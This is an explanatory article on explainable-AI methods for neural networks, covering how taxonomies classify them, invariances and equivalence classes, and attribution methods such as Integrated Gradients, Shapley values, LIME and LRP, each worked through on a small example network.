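# Explainable AI: the families of explanation methods for neural networks, and what invariances reveal about them

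## How explanation methods are classified, and what an invariance is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that show people why a neural network gives the outputs it does. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, could list the rules behind a particular diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A neural network is instead produced by training, which adjusts a great many numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes its rules or labels what each number does, so people need other methods to explain its outputs.

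A model with good test results can still need explaining. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld from asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on held-out records from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern.

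An explanation method takes a trained network, and often one input, and returns something meant to help a person understand the network's behaviour, such as a heat map, a list of training examples, a diagram or a sentence. This output is evidence about what the network has learned, but it is often hard to know how much can be concluded from it. One way to find out is to look for invariances, which are changes that leave something fixed. If two different inputs, or two different networks, would produce the same output from the method, that output cannot be used to distinguish between them.

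Researchers have never agreed on how the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" relate, though the choice of definition does not change what a method computes. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, that explainability implies interpretability instead, and that the two terms are synonyms.

### A network as a function built from layers

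A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each category the picture might belong to. It computes these in layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

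Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A layer's activations together form its representation of that input.

One can cut a network after any layer. Let Φ stand for everything before the cut and Ψ for everything after it. Then, in the notation of Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*,

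f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the hidden representation at the cut. A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The two ReLU terms are the network's hidden units. Both give weight 1 to x1 and x2 and weight 0 to x3, so x3 does not affect the output. The units differ only in their biases, 0 and −1. At x = (1, 1, 1) the hidden activations are (2, 1) and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. At x = (0.2, 0.3, 1) they are (0.5, 0) and the output is 0.5. In general, the output equals x1 + x2 until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

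Many explanation methods use the gradient. For each input number, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when only that number changes slightly. At (0.2, 0.3, 1), the gradient of the example network is (1, 1, 0). At (1, 1, 1), it is (0, 0, 0), because any small change in x1 or x2 moves both hidden units equally and the subtraction cancels it. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but explanation methods mostly use gradients with respect to the inputs, which describe the network's behavior only very near one input. Lipton warns that a gradient map of an image may look very different after a single pixel changes.

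### The usual axes

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers that contain or discuss taxonomies. These shared only three distinctions: whether a method explains one prediction or the whole model, whether it is applied after training or is part of the model's design, and whether it works on any model or only on some types. Methods that study a network's internals must also be classified by what they explain and what form the explanation takes.

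A local explanation concerns one input, such as a heat map over a single X-ray. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, such as a short decision tree that imitates a network on every case it will meet. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines this distinction formally for explanations that are themselves simple models. A simple model explains the original model f locally at an input x* if it approximates f well on all inputs within some distance r of x*, and globally if it does so on the whole region where people intend to use f. On this definition the difference is one of degree, since r can grow. Practice also has intermediate cases, such as explanations for one class of images. SHAP, a widely used scoring method, explains single predictions, but Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebXAII* that users can pool its scores over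 many predictions into a global account.

Some explanation methods are applied after a network is trained, and others are built into the model. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, meaning it works on a finished network. It draws a heat map from the gradients and activations of an image classifier. A concept bottleneck model has a built-in explanation because it first predicts a set of concepts that people have named and then computes its answer from them. Speith reports a common belief that building in the explanation reduces accuracy, but notes that Cynthia Rudin disagrees. She argues that models of this kind can solve most problems given enough time and expertise. A built-in explanation can still be too complex for people to understand. A decision tree with thousands of branches is as opaque as many networks, although a person can still trace one case through it.

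Explanation methods differ in whether they use **only a model's outputs or its internals as well**. LIME perturbs an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it works on any model. Gradient methods need a differentiable model and access to its weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats this axis as independent of the other two, while Speith holds that the question arises only for post-hoc methods. The axis matters for invariance because a method that uses only outputs must give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function, provided that its settings and random samples are the same. A method that uses internals may give different explanations for the two networks.

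**The object explained.** Most explanation methods explain an output. Some explain a single unit, for instance by synthesising an image that activates it strongly. Others explain a whole representation, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from it. Training-data attribution traces a behaviour back to the training examples that contributed to it. Surveys differ in what they include as objects of explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) distinguishes four problems: imitating a model as a whole, inspecting one of its properties, explaining one outcome, and designing a model that is transparent from the start. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) also call for explanations of the data, the set-up of the analysis,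 the learning process and the quality of the model.

Explanation methods can be classified by the form of their answer. Attribution methods return scores for the inputs behind one output. Others return examples, either real ones from the training data or altered inputs that change the output (counterfactuals). Some return rules, such as a set of input features sufficient to determine the output. Methods that work on a network's internals may return concepts, features or circuits, and language models can return explanations in words. The form of an answer does not reliably show how the method obtained it. Speith notes that a simple stand-in model can result from perturbing inputs or from exploiting the network's structure.

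### Published taxonomies, and methods that fit two classes

There are many taxonomies of explanation methods. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) collected terms from more than seventy surveys and had to merge synonyms before proposing their own taxonomy in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

An early classification, by Lipton, divided the field into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it reaches a unique solution. Lipton listed text, visualisations, local explanations and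 explanation by example as forms of post-hoc interpretation. He used the scheme to dispute the assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, since a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is neither simulatable nor decomposable. He also said that the division was not absolute, because some post-hoc analyses try to establish what particular parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

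*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods along four dimensions. One is Lipton's split, renamed "active" and "passive". The others are the object of an explanation, its presentation, and its methodology, which may rest on association, intervention or counterfactuals. The scheme is a set of tags, not a tree, and a method may have several tags even within one dimension.

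The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the evidence they supply. Behavioural methods examine outputs, input attribution identifies influential inputs, concept-based methods look for or impose interpretable representations, and mechanistic methods analyse internal computation. To count as mechanistic, a method must examine a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Of the three schemes, this one bears most directly on what an explanation can prove. It also makes classification depend on what the researcher does. A probe that finds a direction in activation space corresponding to "deceptive" is correlational, and the survey's overview classes it as a concept-based method. If the researcher then alters activations along that direction and the behaviour changes, the probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis.

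Disagreement between taxonomies is common even for famous methods. Speith set out how several of them had filed the same ones:

| Method | One published class | Another published class |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Feature importance, in McDermid and colleagues | Surrogate model, in Samek and Müller |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient-based, in McDermid and colleagues | Local perturbation, in Samek and Müller |
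| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based, in McDermid and colleagues | Use of the network's structure, in Samek and Müller |
| TCAV | Concept model, in Angelov and colleagues | Meta-explanation, in Samek and Müller |
| Counterfactual explanations | Example-based, in McDermid and colleagues | Local explanation, in Belle and Papantonis |

Both labels for LIME are correct, since one describes the surrogate it builds and the other describes the importance scores it takes from the surrogate's coefficients. The two taxonomies assign the attribution methods Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in opposite ways. Either label is defensible for Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's structure to compute gradients but computes them at a series of altered inputs. Newer hybrids are even harder to classify. Zhong's examples include counterfactuals guided by a prior attribution, and his remedy is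 to record the operations a method performs, in order, along with its sources and assumptions. That seems right for judging evidence, because a label such as "post-hoc, local" fits hundreds of methods, and readers can't tell from it what any of them would have returned if the network had been different.

### Invariance and equivalence class

An invariance is a change that leaves something fixed. Unless stated otherwise, it means a change to the input that leaves a chosen activation or output fixed. The equivalence class of an input x at a chosen layer is the set of all inputs x′ that give the same activations there, so that Φ(x′) = Φ(x). Equivalence classes at the output are defined the same way, with the condition f(x′) = f(x).

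In the example network, the earlier input x = (1, 1, 1) has hidden activations (2, 1). Any input with the same activations must have x1 + x2 = 2, and since neither can exceed 1, both must be 1. Only x3 can change, so the equivalence class at the hidden layer is a line segment. The equivalence class at the output is much larger, because the output is 1 for every input with x1 + x2 of at least 1, which is half the volume of the cube of possible inputs.

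The size of a class depends on the input as well as the layer. At (0.5, 0.5, 1) the hidden activations are (1, 0), and every input with x1 + x2 = 1 shares them, so the class is a flat sheet across the cube.

At the input (1, 1, 1), lowering x1 from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1 but changes the hidden activations from (2, 1) to (1, 0). Lowering x3 changes neither the output nor the hidden activations. Looking only at the output for this input, we can't distinguish x1, which the network uses, from x3, which it doesn't.

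The class at the hidden layer always lies inside the class at the output. If Φ(x′) = Φ(x), then Ψ receives the same input in both cases and returns the same result, so f(x′) = f(x). For the same reason, information lost at one layer of a feedforward network cannot be recovered later. The inputs (0.2, 0.8, 1) and (0.8, 0.2, 1) both produce hidden activations (1, 0), so no number of further layers, however they are trained, could recover whether x1 or x2 was larger. Later layers can still make the remaining distinctions easier to read.

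Information theory has a graded form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Write I(X; M) for the mutual information between the input X and a layer's activations M, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For successive layers M1, M2 and so on up to ML,

I(X; M1) ≥ I(X; M2) ≥ … ≥ I(X; ML).

*An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) adds that most layers probably lose some information, because a typical layer is not invertible. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, concludes that combining a layer's activations with those of later layers adds no information about the action.

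All of this assumes that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Many networks have skip connections, which carry earlier activations past intermediate layers. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) examines an image network of this type and finds that some of the inequalities fail. *D2RL* (2020) uses skip connections to feed the original input into the later layers of control networks so that they do not lose it. The argument still holds if Φ(x) includes everything that crosses the cut, including skip connections, rather than just one layer's activations.

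Exact equality is also rare in large networks, where activations are long lists of decimal numbers. Experimenters therefore use inputs whose activations are nearly equal, such as synthesised inputs called model metamers. This weakens the guarantee, because later layers can amplify small differences.

### Invariances of inputs, of weights and of explanations

Training is partly meant to produce input invariance. Rombach and colleagues describe hidden representations as capturing what matters for the task while being invariant to other variation in the data. A face recogniser, for example, should give the same answer in different lighting. But training can also discard a property that people consider essential. A heat map over one image gives little sign of this, because it shows only what influenced the output, and the discarded property had no influence.

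A network's function can also be invariant to changes in its weights. If we double the weights and bias of the first hidden unit in the example network and halve its output weight, the output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations at (1, 1, 1) become (4, 1). Such a change is called a reparameterisation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "implementation invariance" among the properties one may ask of an attribution method: models that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. This property is desirable when explaining the function a model computes. But Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one of them relying on brittle shortcuts. An implementation-invariant explanation of the mechanism would hide that difference.

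An explanation can also stay the same when the network changes, even if the new network computes a different function. For example, the input gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 0) both for the example network and for a network that always outputs 1. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review cases in which researchers built discriminatory models whose SHAP and LIME explanations made them look fair. They conclude that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a decision process is fair. Their formal argument concerns methods that use only inputs and outputs, so it does not by itself rule out evidence from a model's internals. However, access to internals is not enough on its own. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which some attribution methods were insensitive to the model's parameters, so a heat map from such a method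 is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

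## Attribution: scoring the inputs behind one output

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. For an image classifier the input features are usually pixels, and people view the scores as a heat map. For a language model they are tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of computing such scores rests on assumptions, and they sort these into five choices:

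- the value function, which fixes what counts as the model's output when only some of the features are present;
- the reference, or baseline, which is the input that the method compares the real one with;
- the path by which the method moves from the baseline to the input;
- the perturbation distribution, meaning which altered copies of the input the method tries and how much each one counts;
- the conservation rule, which fixes the quantity that the method passes back through the layers without loss.

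The example network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), shows how much these choices matter. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). Two of the simplest methods, the gradient and single-feature occlusion, give the scores (0, 0, 0), while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (½, ½, 0).

### Completeness, sensitivity and linearity

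Nobody has a list of true contributions to check the scores against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that the empirical tests they could think of could not separate errors of the attribution method from errors of the model, so they started instead from properties that good scores should have. Below, φᵢ is the score of feature i, x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

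Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′).

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Second, if the function does not depend on a feature, that feature must get a score of zero. Completeness implies the first part as long as unchanged features score zero, because the one changed feature must then account for the whole difference in output.

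Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of other networks, f = a·g + b·h, then each input's score for f is a times its score for g plus b times its score for h. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble in which several models vote. A feature's score for the ensemble should be the weighted sum of its scores for the members.

In the example network, the output changes by 1 between baseline and input, so the scores (0, 0, 0) violate completeness and (½, ½, 0) satisfy it.

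### The gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, often with the sign dropped. Applied to pixels, it produces a saliency map. The gradient is a natural first choice because in a linear model it equals the vector of weights. It needs no baseline and takes one backward pass, the operation that training also uses. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which amounts to using a baseline of all zeros.

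A gradient is the slope at one point. At (1, 1, 1) the example network is flat, so every score is zero. The output is already at its maximum, and slightly raising or lowering x1 doesn't change it. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient violates even the first half of sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still 0.

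Gradients can also jump. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a single ReLU unit with a bias of −10. Just above x = 10, its output is barely more than 0, yet gradient times input gives x a score of slightly more than 10. Just below x = 10, the score is 0. SmoothGrad reduces this kind of noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with small random changes. It does little about saturation. In the example network, a copy has a nonzero gradient only if its random changes lower x1 + x2 from 2 to below 1.

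### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces part of the input and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

On images, occlusion usually slides a patch across the picture. It handles the one-variable function above correctly because it changes the input enough to leave the flat region. Changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, so x gets a score of 1.

Removing one feature at a time still fails on the example network. With x1 set to 0, the sum x1 + x2 is 1, which is enough to keep the output at 1. The same holds for x2. Each feature is redundant while the other is present, so the output drops from 1 to 0 only when both are removed.

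When features affect the output only in combination, occlusion overstates their total effect instead. For the function x1·x2 at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the change from removing both. A low occlusion score means only that the output changes little when that feature is removed and the others are kept. The model may still use the feature.

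### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example network, the points on the line are (α, α, α), so x1 + x2 = 2α. In the first half, the sum is below 1 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). In the second half, the output is constant and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The average gradient is (½, ½, 0), and since each feature changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, these averages are the scores.

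Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line from x′ to x, the output's rate of change is a sum over features, where each term is the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature times the feature's rate of change along the line. Integrating this sum along the line gives f(x) − f(x′). Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their gradients. The example network is one ReLU unit minus another, so its scores are the first unit's scores, (1, 1, 0), minus the second's, (½, ½, 0), which gives (½, ½, 0).

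A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the attributions' total against f(x) − f(x′). With five equally spaced points on the example network, only the first two fall on the slope, so x1 and x2 get 0.4 each. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, so five points are too few.

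The path need not be a straight line. Raising x1 to 1 first and then x2 gives (1, 0, 0), because the output finishes rising before x2 changes. The opposite order gives (0, 1, 0). All three paths satisfy completeness, since the total depends only on the endpoints. But Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry, meaning that it always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

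The baseline matters at least as much. With (1, 0, 0) as the baseline, where the output is already 1, the same network at the same input gets the scores (0, 0, 0). These scores are correct, but they explain a different quantity, the change in the output from its value at (1, 0, 0). A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero, however much the network relies on it. With the usual black baseline for images, the pixels of a black cat score zero even if the classifier recognises the cat by its colour.

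Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal. The second condition rules out an image altered by tiny adversarial changes so that its score for "elephant" is zero. For text they use the all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word. For networks that take DNA sequences as input, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the background frequencies of the four letters, and also by averaging over shuffled versions of the sequence. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training data avoids choosing a single one, but the scores then explain how the output differs from the output for typical data, rather than for an input with no signal.

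### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them, add the features one by one in some order, record how much the output rises when each one arrives, and average over all possible orders. In a formula, with N the set of all d features and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present,

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

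The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

In the example network, absent features take their baseline value of 0. Whichever of x1 and x2 is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. Adding x3 never changes the output, so x3 gets 0. Each order corresponds to a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input, and the Shapley values average the attributions from these paths, which are (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0).

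The gradient and single-feature occlusion test the network only at or next to (1, 1, 1), where it is saturated and x1 and x2 can each substitute for the other. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also use inputs between (1, 1, 1) and the baseline, including some where changing x1 or x2 changes the output.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give ½ to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

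Even when the two methods agree, they can give the same scores to quite different functions. At (1, 1, 1), both give (½, ½, 0) for the example network, which needs only one of x1 and x2; for x1·x2, which needs both; and for (x1 + x2)/2, in which each contributes separately. A reader therefore cannot tell from the scores whether x1 alone would have been enough.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They observed that several methods all explain a prediction by a sum,

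g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φd·zd,

where each zᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked for three properties. The sum must match the real output when everything is present; absent features must get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its score must not fall. Once v is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy all three. The proof leaves v itself open, and much of the later argument about SHAP concerns that choice.

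### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies in which random parts are missing. In images, grey replaces a missing patch.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
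5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, allowing only a few parts to have nonzero coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

The neighbourhood is the perturbation distribution of the taxonomy, and it can determine the scores. In the example network, suppose LIME uses all eight combinations of present and absent features, no limit on the number of coefficients, and a weight that shrinks by a factor r for each feature removed. The best linear fit then gives x1 and x2 a score of r/(1 + r) each and x3 a score of 0. With r = 1, all copies count equally and x1 and x2 each score ½. With r = 0.1, they each score about 0.09, because nearly all the weight falls on copies where the output hasn't changed. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood therefore has the same problems with saturation and redundancy as the gradient and occlusion. A wide neighbourhood avoids these problems, but at r = 1 the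 fitted model predicts 1.25 for the original input, where the real output is 1.

Lundberg and Lee found weights that fix this, and they call the resulting method Kernel SHAP. A copy with |z| of d parts present gets the weight (d − 1)/[C(d, |z|)·|z|·(d − |z|)], where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| parts out of d. With these weights, the regression returns exact Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, which forces the fit to match the model's output on both.

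Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The highest-scoring words for one post included "Posting", which comes from the message header. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Attribution works well here because a reader who sees that word can check the data. But it depends on scoring parts that can express the model's reason. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

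### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation rule: the relevances in every layer must add up to f(x). Their basic formula for the share that unit i gets from unit k in the layer above is

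R(i←k) = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight from i to k. Each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it fed forward.

In the example network, the output is 1 and the two hidden units contribute 2 and −1 to it, which are also their relevances. The first unit passes 1 to each of x1 and x2, and the second passes −½ to each. The input totals are (½, ½, 0), the same as for Integrated Gradients.

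This calculation leaves the second unit's bias of −1 out of the sum in the denominator. If the bias counts as another input, the second unit passes −1 to x1, −1 to x2 and +1 to its own bias. The scores are then (0, 0, 0), the same as gradient times input gives, and all the relevance goes to the bias. Both versions conserve the total. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation does not determine a unique answer, and practitioners have added further rules. One adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero, and another gives more weight to positive contributions.

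DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, applies the same idea to differences from a baseline. For each ReLU, it divides the change in output by the change in input. This ratio can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero. Between baseline and input, the sum entering the example network's first ReLU rises by 2 and its output also rises by 2, so the ratio is 1. The sum entering the second rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. Each of x1 and x2 therefore gets a score of 1 − ½ = ½. LRP and DeepLIFT are fast and handle saturation, but they can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function if the networks are built differently.

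The gradient at (1, 1, 1) is zero only because the responses of the two hidden units cancel. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) applies this observation to ReLU networks in general. It rewrites a trained network as g − h, where neither g nor h can decrease when one of its inputs increases, and computes scores on the two parts before the subtraction. On VGG16, an image classifier, the highest score from one version of the method landed on the object in 94% of cases, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for random scores. However, this test measures whether a method finds the object, which may not be what the network used. On another measure in the same benchmark, random scores beat both that version and Integrated Gradients.

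### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the maps respond to things like object parts and still record position. For a class with score y, they average the gradient over each map Aᵏ, which has Z positions, to get that map's weight:

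αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The heat map is then ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The ReLU discards regions that lower the class score, which often belong to another object in the image.

On VGG networks, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches over the image. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM can give a different map for each animal, while guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method, gives nearly the same map for both. But the grid is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Averaging the gradients can also mislead, because a feature map that raises the score in one corner and lowers it equally in another has an average gradient of zero and drops out of the result. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each activation by the gradient at the same position. Grad-CAM's scores do not add up to the output, and its most important choice, which layer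 to use, is not among Sarpong and Commey's five.

### What it means to remove a feature

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so something must take its place. Shapley methods have two main ways of supplying it. The marginal way draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional way draws them only from cases that match the present features:

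v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two versions agree when the features are independent, which real features rarely are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version, but their practical approximations assume independence and so estimate the marginal version instead.

A small data set shows the difference. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, x1 and x2 are independent coin tosses, and x3 always equals x1. The example network's average output is ¾, so at (1, 1, 1) there is ¼ to divide among the features. The marginal Shapley values are (⅛, ⅛, 0), and the conditional ones are (1/12, 1/12, 1/12). The network does not use x3, but x3 gets a nonzero conditional score because learning that x3 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1, which raises the expected output as much as learning x1 directly. Conditional scores therefore violate the second half of sensitivity.

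Suppose we add 10(x1 − x3) to the network. The new term is zero on every real input, so the network's outputs on those inputs and the conditional scores stay the same. The marginal scores become (5⅛, ⅛, −5). Computing them requires running the network on inputs with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, a combination that never occurs, and these runs largely determine the scores.

Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, prefer the conditional version because the marginal one tests the model on inputs that never occur in the data. The marginal version seems the better default for studying what a network has learned to compute, since it never credits an input that the network ignores,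 although its scores may describe behaviour that no user will ever encounter.

The same problem affects any method that alters inputs. Training fits the network's outputs only on inputs like the training data, so its outputs on other inputs may be almost anything. A grey square placed on a photograph of a dog hides part of the dog but also adds sharp edges, and either change could lower the score. The straight line used by Integrated Gradients passes through dimmed images that may never have appeared in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the half-baseline, half-input mixtures behind Shapley values produce artefacts for similar reasons. Some researchers use a generative model to fill the removed region with plausible content. This keeps the input realistic, but if the model restores a missing ear from the rest of the dog, the score barely changes and the ear looks unimportant.

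### Cost

Computing exact Shapley values for d features takes 2^d evaluations, one for each subset of features. That is about a million for 20 features, which Sarpong and Commey give as the practical limit. Shapley values can also be estimated by averaging over random orders of the features. But a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so if each pixel is a feature, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and halving the random error takes four times as many orders. Grouping pixels into a few dozen patches reduces the computation, as does Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP computes exact values in polynomial time, but it works on ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks.

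| Method | Main choice the user makes | Computation for one input | Scores for the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Whether to multiply by the input | One backward pass | (0, 0, 0) |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | What replaces the feature | One run per feature | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline and path | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | (½, ½, 0) |
| Exact Shapley values | Value function | 2^d evaluations | (½, ½, 0) |
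| LIME | Perturbation distribution | Often thousands of runs | From near (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0) |
| LRP | Conservation rule | One backward pass | (½, ½, 0) or (0, 0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT | Baseline and propagation rule | One backward pass | (½, ½, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | Layer | One partial backward pass | Does not apply |

### Transformers and long texts

Most of these methods were developed when image classifiers were the main concern. Today's language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each token take in information from other tokens, with weights computed afresh for each input. These weights resemble attribution scores but are weak evidence of what mattered to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace influence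 through the whole network, but it leaves out each layer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

LRP needed new rules for transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied special rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance properly through the MLPs. Later versions cover both and take little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a form of LRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so it needs only one backward pass. The paper applies this to forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many inputs to get a global measure of each input's importance.

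Writing rules for every new architecture is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records for computing gradients. It moves backwards through the graph, normally processing each operation only after all the relevance due there has arrived. When it cannot complete a step yet, it passes back a placeholder, the "promise" of the title, and records the operations needed to fill it in later.

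Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the gradient with a "pullback". A gradient through an attention layer includes each input's effect on the attention weights. The pullback holds those weights fixed at their current values and treats the network as a linear model for the input being explained. In plain ReLU networks the pullback equals the gradient, so they also soften the on-off switching of ReLU units in the backward pass. They swapped gradients for pullbacks in four methods on two convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and scores improved in 46 of 60 comparisons. All the tests used images, so they don't show how well pullbacks work on text.

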